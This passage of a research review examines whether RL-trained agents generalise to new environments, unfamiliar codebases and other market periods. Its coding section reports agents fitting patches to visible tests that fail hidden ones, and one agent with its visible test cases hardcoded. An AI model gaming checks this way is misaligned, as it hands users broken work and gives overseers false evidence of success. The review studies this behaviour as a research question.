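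This result suggests that variety in the observations makes an agent less reliant on incidental features of its training environment, much as a third object did for the robot arm described earlier. But the agent still scored below its starting model in 14 of the 15 held-out tests, so the variety mostly made the drop in performance smaller.

The second change was to let the agent reason in words before each action. After household training, the agent built on the second starting model scored 30.5% on shopping if it reasoned step by step and only 1.0% if it did not. Reasoning made little difference to how well the agent could do in the household itself. With the first starting model, the agent that acted immediately scored slightly higher there, 77% against 73%. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents without explicit reasoning learn brittle patterns that work only in the training environment.

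That may be right, but the comparison lacks a control. The agents that trained without reasoning were also tested without it, but the paper compares them with a starting model that was allowed to reason. Some of the difference may come from acting without reasoning in an unfamiliar environment, rather than from what the agents learned. Testing the starting model without reasoning would show how much. There were also exceptions, mostly in Sokoban, where agents that had trained without reasoning in other environments sometimes did better.

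### Which strategies survive training

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked for similar effects in written questions instead of interactive environments. They compared 18 published RL-trained models with the same models before RL training, using 16 benmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge-based reasoning in fields such as law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

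These averages are weak evidence about transfer. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, so they had no gain to carry over. Some scores probably also reflect formatting problems. For example, a model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe medical questions on which random guessing would score far higher.

Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics also improved programming, but neither mathematics nor programming improved knowledge-based reasoning. Training on knowledge questions improved mathematics but lowered the average score on other knowledge questions. They attribute these results to the structure of the reasoning, since mathematics and programming both proceed by fixed logical steps,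 whereas a legal question and a medical one may have little in common.

The starting model also made a difference. Mathematics training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average outside mathematics by 1.8 points, but raised Llama 3.2-3B's by 1.4. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, discussed earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that the starting model also mattered for larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Differences between model families could therefore partly explain why Xi and colleagues' Qwen agents mostly improved in new environments while Liu and colleagues' Llama agents mostly got worse.

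Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce both outcomes. They treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Let π₀ be the starting model's probabilities for each strategy on a new task, M the set of strategies that work there, and S the set that training has supported most on problems with similar features. In an idealised limit, the probability that the trained model chooses a working strategy is

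π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

Training in effect deletes the strategies outside S and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Suppose a model looks for information by searching for key terms 20% of the time, searching for the whole question 30%, and going through every item 50%. (These figures are invented.) If training supports the two kinds of search equally, it leaves them at 40% and 60%, and the third strategy disappears. On a new task where only key terms work, the chance of choosing a working strategy doubles from 20% to 40%. On a task that requires going through every item, such as looking for an apple in a house, that chance falls from 50% to zero.

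This resembles what search training did to Xi and colleagues' larger model, which improved at shopping and got worse at household tasks. The derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions, and the experiments behind it used reasoning questions, so it is at most suggestive about agents. But it shows how an agent could fail in a new environment without having learned a shortcut. The strategies that survive training may be sound ways to do the training tasks, and the agent may fail only because it lost another strategy that the new environment requires.

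### Experiments where transfer succeeded

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) present the optimistic view in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). They trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to the changed versions, while models trained only by SFT struggled. The reinforcement learning followed an initial stage of SFT, which was needed to stabilize the model's output format.

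These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. The game was otherwise the same, and the model received the new rules in words, so it had little else to work out. In this report's terms, this is a new regime rather than a new kind of environment. The test is still useful, because a model that had only memorised what to do under the old rule would have failed it.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in generalisation may also be smaller than it appears. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning generalises much better when it uses as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning does, and that a carefully mixed dataset works far better than one written entirely by a larger model. So part of the advantage may come from the amount and variety of the solutions that reinforcement learning learns from.

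*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to much more varied tasks. The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where they can run commands and edit files. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models on general questions about documents stored in the sandbox, then tested them on mathematics, science, instruction-following, long documents and software repair.

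Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, improved in all seven areas. In mathematics, its score in the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3%. Not all of that gain is new ability, because the starting model scored 46.0% without the sandbox and did worse when it had to use one. It used the sandbox aimlessly, averaging 23.7 turns per task, which training reduced to 7.0. Some improvement remains after allowing for this, since across the six areas with scores for both conditions, the trained model in the sandbox beat the better of the starting model's two scores by an average of 5.7 points.

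The other model, with 30 billion parameters, already used the sandbox well. Its scores rose in five areas and fell slightly in two, for an average gain of 2.4 points. Much of what transferred was therefore probably skill at using the computer, which the larger model had from the start. That skill is useful across quite different tasks, but only if the agent has the same computer. These agents kept the same tools in every test, unlike Xi and colleagues' agents.

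Surge AI trained the largest models in these experiments. The company sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their benefits transfer. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in a single pass through 1,000 customer-support tasks at an invented seller of computer parts. A language model graded the agent's answers against criteria written by experts. The success rate on new tasks in the same environment rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The table shows the results on four outside tests.

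| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many programs | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The customer-service test closely resembles the training environment, so the gain there is not surprising. The gain on Toolathlon is more impressive because its tasks include managing servers and marking students' work. The trained agent solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 for the starting model. It also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9, whereas BabyAI training had made Xi and colleagues' agent much briefer. Mehta and colleagues suggest that their agent had learned to explore more thoroughly and check its results.

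In an undated post, Surge AI reports a similar experiment with Qwen3.5-122B. Success on new tasks from the training collection rose by 17.3 points, and scores on outside tests rose by 9.6 points (Toolathlon), 5.3 (τ²-Bench) and 3.5 (BFCL). These gains cover both supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed, so they do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Surge AI says that the tasks in its training collection, "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", do not overlap with the Toolathlon benchmark, but judging by the name, the two seem similar in kind.

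Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of their environment, the variety of its tasks and the quality of its scoring. They did not train on a less realistic version for comparison, and other results suggest that realism is unnecessary. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles led to a higher score in the science laboratory (13.0%) than training on household tasks did (10.0%), even though the household tasks are much more like the laboratory tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train search agents in fictional worlds generated by rules, without a human or language model, and the agents became better at searching for real information.

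### Model size, distance and variety

Four of these experiments report gains both on new tasks in the training environment and on tests in other environments. The averages below come from different benchmarks, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Experiment | Parameters (billions) | Average held-in gain (points) | Average held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 3 | 50.7 | 3.3 |
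| Xi and colleagues | 7 | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, first starting model | 8 | 35.6 | −9.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, second starting model | 8 | 36.3 | −4.4 |
| Surge AI | 122 | 17.3 | 6.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 357 | 11.4 | 5.2 |

Comparisons within a single experiment don't support the idea that transfer improves with model size, although the two largest models have the best held-out gains. Xi and colleagues' two models had almost the same average, and in the sandbox the 4-billion-parameter model gained more than the 30-billion one. When Hu and colleagues compared published models of different sizes from the same families, the gain in the training domain grew faster with size than the gain elsewhere. None of these comparisons includes a model above 32 billion parameters, and the academic experiments from late 2026 also used small models. The largest models' advantage could be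 real, but Surge AI's environments, tests and methods differ from the others in too many ways to show it.

The table also suggests that the more training changes an agent, the more its performance drops in other environments. Liu and colleagues tested this by training in Sokoban for twice as long. With the first starting model, the held-in gain rose from 36.0 to 67.9 points, but the household score fell only from 20.5% to 19.2%, and the shopping score rose from 15.0% to 15.8%. But Hu and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics and other domains widened during training before it levelled off. The amount of training seems to matter, but it doesn't explain why some agents improve in other environments and others get worse.

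The distance between the environments explains rather more. The clearest successes kept something important the same, such as the game, the computer or the type of work, while Xi and colleagues changed the task, the observations and the available actions together. But the Sokoban result shows that apparent similarity is a poor guide to distance. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks that combine several environments. On average, the agents improved even on the outside tasks least similar to their training, and their gains were not consistently larger on more similar tasks.

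Some direct evidence also supports variety in training. Xi and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in all of them, although this left no environment held out. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on a mixture of two game-like environments and observed some improvement in a simulated computer terminal not used in training. In *State2State* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on laboratory tasks written by people transferred little to the household. A preliminary training stage built from exploration of the laboratory transferred better. Random exploration worked better than exploration guided by a strong language model, which the paper attributes to the greater depth and diversity of what random exploration found.

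The sandbox experiment is the cleanest comparison because it trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data with the same tools. Training on general documents raised scores outside mathematics by an average of 6.8 points. Training on mathematics alone raised them by 5.6 points, so a wide range of subjects was not essential. The mathematics score in the sandbox rose to 53.3% when the documents were in files that the agent had to find and read, but only to 37.7% when the text was in the prompt. This fits the idea that transfer depends less on the subject of the training tasks than on which strategies they reward and whether the new tasks need the same strategies.

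Training on software tasks transferred least. It raised the software score from 11.2% to 17.4%, but the average gain in the six other areas was only 0.2 points.

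## Codebases the agent has not seen

Training on software tasks may not help an agent much with other kinds of work, but developers of coding agents mainly want them to work on unfamiliar codebases. An agent can depend on familiar codebases because the model was trained on them before reinforcement learning, or because reinforcement learning taught it habits that work only there. Most studies of unfamiliar codebases test only finished models, so they cannot separate these causes, but a few from 2026 compare a model before and after reinforcement learning.

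### How tests become a reward

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the repository as it stood before the fix, along with the bug report, or "issue". Two sets of tests then score its patch. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked.

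Many training environments use the same two sets of tests. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, set the reward to the share of fail-to-pass tests that the patch passes, or to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. A patch that passes 3 of 12 fail-to-pass tests gets 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature gets zero. Partial credit helps on hard tasks. Under an all-or-nothing reward, eight attempts that each had a 10% chance of success would all fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the agent would learn nothing from them.

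An agent could earn this reward by remembering where a project keeps certain kinds of code. It could also rely on habits that suit one test framework, such as always running the same test command. If it can see the tests, it could write a patch that passes them and does little else.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested whether models had memorized file locations. They gave ten models only the text of an issue and the name of the repository, and asked which file needed editing. The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified issues, but accuracy reached only about 53% on issues from seven other popular repositories, including NumPy and pandas. A gap remained after they removed issues that contained a file path or an import statement, so the models were not simply copying the answer from the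 issue text.

In another test, models received the code just before each place the real fix changed. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the changed passages word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, which is strong evidence of memorisation.

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular issues and are also biased towards the benchmark's twelve repositories. The second conclusion is less certain because of the results on 217 newer issues they collected from those same repositories. In the paper's chart, the ten models average about 50% on these issues, the same as on the outside repositories, although the paper's text gives higher figures for the newer issues. If the chart is right, the models did worse because the issues were new, and changing the repository made no further difference.

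*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) provides some evidence that the repository matters too. On its fresh tasks, the best agent solved 22.96% of those from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of those from other repositories, even though the other repositories had only about half as many files.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new tasks automatically, so that developers can test a model on issues written after its release. Its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Fresh tasks also guard against overfitting in an agent's harness, which developers often tune on parts of SWE-bench. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks newer than the model. Memorization may explain some of that gap, but the new tasks may also be harder.

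### Other languages, other work and altered code

Changing the programming language lowers scores considerably. On 75 issues from C# repositories, the best model in Liang and colleagues' study named the right file 36% of the time. These repositories were about as large as SWE-bench's, but C# file paths may be harder to guess.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) changes the kind of task instead. Its 500 tasks come from 246 repositories, mostly in Python. Some are repairs that require knowledge of other repositories or of a scientific field. Others require adapting a codebase to a new version of a library, or building a whole repository from a description. The best agent using OpenHands, an open-source harness, averaged 46.12 out of 100.

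A low score on such tasks is poor evidence of a shortcut. The average solution changes about 1,040 lines of code, compared with about 12 in SWE-bench Verified. Missing knowledge also explains some of the failures. When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.4 to search the web, its average score rose from 48.48 to 56.65, and its success on scientific repairs rose from 41.7% to 61.1%.

Altering a familiar repository gives more control. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) changed the repositories of SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. It routed imports through chains of extra files and moved constants out of the code that used them. It also renamed the file that needed editing and placed similar-looking decoys nearby, which breaks the file-name cue. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

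However, the changes were meant to make agents read more, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2, so even an agent without a shortcut would probably have lost some points. In the original repositories, GPT-5 inspected only one file for 53.8% of the issues it solved. This may mean that it remembered where to look, or that many of the bugs were easy to find.

### Renaming a familiar codebase

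*Schrödinger's Code Repository* comes closer to isolating memory. Before the main experiment, human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model a piece at a time, without showing it any code. Every model tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, such as naming an affected file that had not yet appeared in the prompt. On more than 18%, the model recalled details of the actual patch or its tests.

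The researchers then disguised the repositories in four ways:

1. **The issue.** A language model rewrote the text, and a second model and a human engineer checked that it still described the same task.
2. **The names.** Directories, files, classes and functions received new names. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program showed the agent the new names and converted its commands back, so the original code still ran underneath.
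3. **The order.** Functions and classes appeared in a different order within each file.
4. **The code.** Passages near the fault took a different form but behaved the same.

For the last two changes, the researchers kept a disguised version only if the existing features still passed their tests and the bug remained. They limited these changes to files that the real fix had modified. The scores are averages over three disguised versions of each task.

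| What changed | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| The issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| The names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| The order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| The code near the fault | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. These scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others.

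Renaming had by far the largest effect, and rewriting the issue had almost none. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 20 actions per task instead of 11, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 100 instead of 46. More than 80% of the extra actions went into finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. On one Django bug, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch. *Saving SWE-Bench*, a 2025 paper by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also alters benchmark tasks, to make them more realistic.

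These results might instead reflect worse names, since good names help any programmer and `LedgerSuite` may describe a set of database queries less well than `QuerySet` does. As a control, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, and the researchers conclude that the disguise does not make tasks intrinsically harder.

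The control is weaker than it looks, because 17.27% is only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had cut this score by about a quarter, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The number of actions is more convincing, because it rose by only 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified, as one would expect if the disguise mainly removed familiarity.

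Familiar names therefore probably help these agents, but most of their performance does not depend on the names. The three models in the table kept between 76% and 92% of their original scores. Some of the remaining performance may still come from memorization, because a model that has memorized a bug fix can apply the same idea under new names.

An agent that will maintain Django can legitimately rely on knowing where to find code in the Django repository, but that knowledge is of little use to a customer with a private codebase.

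### One model before and after reinforcement learning

The models' memory of Django probably comes mostly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and public code. But their developers may also have used reinforcement learning on tasks from the same repositories. Because these experiments tested only fully trained models, they can't show how much each kind of training contributed.

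Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on recorded repairs of 230 SWE-bench Verified issues, then trained it on the same issues with GRPO. They tested the model on the remaining 270 issues, 180 from the training repositories and 90 from repositories left out of both stages, and on SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of 731 harder issues.

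Two other studies report scores on outside benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained on tasks derived from existing source code. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks written by experts at Surge AI. Both studies used DeepSWE, a benchmark in which agents add new features across 91 repositories.

| Study and test | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain (points) |
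|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues: new issues, training repositories | 36.7% | 44.4% | 7.7 |
| Mohsin and colleagues: repositories left out | 32.2% | 40.0% | 7.8 |
| Mohsin and colleagues: SWE-bench Pro | 15.7% | 20.2% | 4.5 |
| *CodeMidas*: its own validation tasks | 35.0% | 44.7% | 9.7 |
| *CodeMidas*: DeepSWE | 10.0% | 21.7% | 11.7 |
| Mehta and colleagues: SWE-bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
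| Mehta and colleagues: DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |

In the first study, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by almost the same amount in the held-out repositories as in the training repositories. If the agent had mainly learned where the training repositories keep their code, the gain should have been smaller in the held-out ones. The agent did score lower in the held-out repositories, but that was also true before training.

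This evidence is encouraging but limited. A gain of 7.8 points on 90 issues means seven more issues solved. SWE-bench Verified has twelve repositories, so the 90 issues come from fewer than twelve, perhaps only a few. Mohsin and colleagues also used all 500 issues while developing their method, and the model may have seen any of these repositories in pretraining. The comparison subtracts what the model could already do with anything it memorized, but reinforcement learning may have made that material easier to use, as random rewards seem to have done in mathematics.

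The other two studies are inconclusive. Mehta and colleagues checked that none of their training tasks overlapped with the benchmarks, but the two sets could still share repositories. They also report no score on new tasks from their own collection, so their gains can't be compared with a held-in gain. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that versions of a model trained on software repair, including one trained by reinforcement learning, generalised better than the base version to new tasks and other programming languages.

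A benchmark is no longer fully held out if researchers use it to select an agent, even if the agent trained on other repositories. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained on ten repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified, but used scores on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to help choose which saved version of the agent to report.

Some gains do seem tied to the training setup. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model to repair code with a fixed procedure based on Agentless. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.4 points with that procedure but by only 1.0 with OpenHands. Both gains are small, so the difference could be noise. By contrast, Mehta and colleagues' model improved by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with a harness it had not used in training.

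None of these studies disguised a repository and tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. That experiment would show whether training made the agent more dependent on familiar names. For example, GPT-5.4-mini now loses 11 points when the repository is disguised. If it had lost 5 points before reinforcement learning, training would account for about 6 of the 11.

### Patches fitted to visible tests

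A patch can also overfit its tests. Real issues rarely come with tests, so many agents write their own and revise the patch until it passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that passed the agent's own tests still failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

In one example, Django's admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's format. The test written for this issue checked a single valid value. The revised patch passed this test but displayed an empty placeholder for values that could not be converted to JSON. One of the hidden tests used such a value and checked that the page showed it as text.

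Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) were wrong. For GPT-4o, 33.0% were wrong. Revision made this worse, as 14 of the 22 additional Claude patches that passed only after revision failed the hidden tests. When the generated test was hidden and the model was told only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 patches that passed after revision were still wrong.

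Ahmed and colleagues trained no models, so their result concerns the repair procedure rather than learned behavior. But reinforcement learning could teach an agent the same behavior if the reward came from tests the agent could see or write. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by hiding the fail-to-pass tests, as does SWE-bench.

Mohsin and colleagues also rewarded the agent for writing tests that reject wrong patches. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's tests accepted 27.0% of the wrong patches in a fixed collection. Rewarding correct patches alone reduced this to 22.0%, and rewarding good tests as well reduced it to 12.6%. The agent also solved more issues at the first attempt with the added reward (43.0%) than without it (39.6%).

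Overfitting can be much worse when an agent builds a whole program from a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The builder sees a written requirement and two example cases for each new agent, which is then tested on six hidden cases. The paper reports that some agents scored above 90 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

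Five models each attempted ten such tasks. Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases. The agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 across all 50 runs, so a high visible score did not indicate a better agent. One of these 11 agents had its two visible cases written directly into its code.

Overfitting is only part of the explanation. The hidden cases are designed to cover requirements that the examples leave out. Of the hidden runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or timed out.

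A second group of tasks gives a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builders raised an existing agent's score by 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that matched keywords in a task to instructions prepared for the visible categories, and the visible score rose by 59.4 points while the hidden score fell by 15.1.

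That is a shortcut in the program the model wrote, like the game harnesses that Lehmann and Vahdati's models fitted to five development games. Wang and colleagues tested finished models, so their result does not show whether reinforcement learning caused this behavior. Adding visible cases did not reliably help. On two of the building tasks, going from none to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points, but going to four added nothing on one task and cut the score from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other.

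## Markets in other periods and conditions

For a trading agent, a held-out regime can be another period, asset or exchange. Traders usually classify periods by direction (rising or falling) and by how much prices swing from day to day (calm or volatile). An agent trained only in a rising market can learn to buy and hold any available asset, because nearly every purchase earns a reward there, but this strategy loses money once prices fall.

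Most published tests use general language models prompted to trade, not agents trained by reinforcement learning on markets. They are therefore more useful for interpreting trading results than for finding out what agents learn from such training.

### Why profit in a rising market is weak evidence of skill

Four measures recur in these studies:

- *Return* is the change in a portfolio's value as a share of its starting value.
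- The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of returns.
- *Beta* is exposure to the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.8 tends to move 0.8% when the market moves 1%.
- *Alpha* is the part of the return that exposure does not explain.

They fit together as

return = cash rate + beta × (market return − cash rate) + alpha.

Suppose that cash pays 4% a year, and that two agents with no skill each keep a fixed share of their money in a fund that tracks the market. (The figures are invented.)

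| | Year when the market rises 20% | Year when it falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | +4.0% | +4.0% |
| Agent with 80% in the market | +16.8% | −15.2% |
| Agent with 30% in the market | +8.8% | −3.2% |

Both agents have an alpha of zero in both years, but a test in one regime could make either look skilled. The first agent beats cash by 12.8 points in the rising year and trails it by 19.2 points in the falling year. The second beats the market by 16.8 points in the falling year, but only because it held less of the market.

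Holding the market is a sensible policy for someone saving over several decades, and *Trading-R1* (2025) deliberately skewed a language model's training labels towards the stock market's long-term rise before applying GRPO. The same policy is a shortcut if the designer wants an agent that also copes with falling markets.

### Matched periods before and after the training cutoff

A language model may also have read about the period in which it is tested. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agent designs, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The market returned 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second.

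The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. The comparison is informative because the market's return was nearly the same in both periods, at 13.79% and 13.35%. An agent that held a fixed share of the market and remembered nothing would have earned only about 3% less in the second period. If the market had been flat in late 2024, the same agent would have earned almost nothing in that period, and the drop could have been mistaken for evidence that it had relied on memory.

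However, the periods match on only one number. Different stocks led the market in 2021 and 2024, and interest rates, which the Sharpe ratio subtracts, were much higher in 2024. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such tests, argues that a later period always brings new market conditions, so a decline alone cannot identify memorisation. One control would be to run the same agents on a model whose training ended before 2021. If the agents' returns fell as much, memorisation would not explain the decline.

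Li and colleagues also altered what the agents saw, for instance by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues attribute this to memory, but an agent that nearly always predicts a rise would produce the same result. In a separate quiz on market history, three models scored between 85% and 93% on average, depending on the type of question. The models clearly know market history, but the quiz does not show that agents trade on that knowledge.

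### Hiding names and dates

Another approach keeps the period the same but hides which period it is. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six language models through three periods of the US stock market: a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In "blind" runs, codes replaced company names, day numbers replaced dates, and every price series started at 100.

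Across 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent saw real names, the run with names returned 1.3 points more on average. Its beta was 0.21 higher on average, and higher in 38 of the pairs. Seeing real names mostly led the agents to take on more market exposure, and there was no sign that it improved their stock picking.

The models still remembered the period. When asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better with names than without. This seems to conflict with *Profit Mirage*, but the models and agent designs differ, and a model may use its memory in one task and not in another.

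*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents KTD-FIN, a benchmark built on 300 large Chinese stocks. The benchmark masks company names and dates separately, with four conditions that hide neither, only the names, only the dates, or both. To check the masking, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stock and date from the masked data. The best model got both roughly right in 1.5% of cases.

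Step-3.5-Flash was the only model that traded at all four levels. When it could see names, it justified purchases by calling a company a "liquor leader" or a defensive utility, although it had received only prices and trading volumes. It cited only recent returns and volatility when everything was hidden. Its median return hardly changed (−2.1% with names and dates, −1.8% without), so in this case masking affected the stated reasons far more than the results.

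### Separating exposure from stock selection

Masking can limit an agent's use of memory, but a masked agent can still profit just by holding stocks while the market rises. Both benchmarks therefore also break down returns by source. Wang regressed each run's daily returns on four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. In the median run, exposure to these factors accounted for 78% of the return, with each component counted by its absolute size.

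None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of daily returns gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only an alpha of about 14% a year would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

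In 2022, when the market fund fell 18.6%, all six models lost less on average. They had only 44% of their money in stocks, so they resemble the invented agent with 30% in the market. They also timed their changes in exposure badly. In the 2020 crash, they held 69% in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Zhu and colleagues divide each day's return into a component common to all stocks, a component from *style* (such as a preference for volatile stocks), and a remainder, which they treat as stock selection. The table shows four of their ten agents from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden.

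| Agent | Common | Style | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Nine of the ten agents had negative selection, including the one with the highest total. The four with the worst selection also traded the most, so constant switching may have hurt them more than poor judgement of individual companies.

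The methods answer different questions, and a convincing test needs more than one of them.

| Method | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar periods before and after the cutoff (Li and colleagues) | Memory from the market's overall rise | Other differences between the periods |
| The same period with and without names (Wang; Zhu and colleagues) | Reliance on identities from reliance on the data shown | Whether hidden identities would have helped in another task |
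| Attribution of returns (Wang; Zhu and colleagues) | Stock selection from market and style exposure | Whether good selection came from skill, memory or luck |

### How few regimes most tests cover

Two reviews from 2026 found that tests across several market regimes are rare. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) surveyed 14 systems and found that most tests cover six to twelve months of a single regime. TradingAgents reported extraordinarily high Sharpe ratios, between 5.6 and 8.2, from three months in which the stocks it traded were rallying. FinMem reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares, but a re-evaluation that used a slightly different period and included trading costs found a 22% loss.

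Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies and checked whether the 14 eligible ones reported separate results for at least two defined market periods. They count four that did in their text, but six in their summary table. Both counts are less than half of the eligible studies, even though the criterion is easy to meet.

Trading strategies tend to look worse in longer tests. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that the apparent advantage of language-model strategies shrank when the tests covered longer periods and more stocks. The strategies gained too little in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones.

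A large number of trades does not make up for a short test. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two fleets of prompted agents, one trading real cryptocurrency and the other mostly using simulated money at live prices. Neither fleet could predict the direction of prices. The paper's first rule for analysis is to treat the market day, not the trade, as the unit of evidence, because positions opened on the same day depend on the same price movements. Agents also act as though they copy one another. In the first fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour.

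Barton and colleagues found that intervals calculated from individual positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, which is a design effect of about 6. The 6,400 positions in one of their analyses therefore contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Those positions also span only 47 days of one summer, so they are a single sample of market conditions.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

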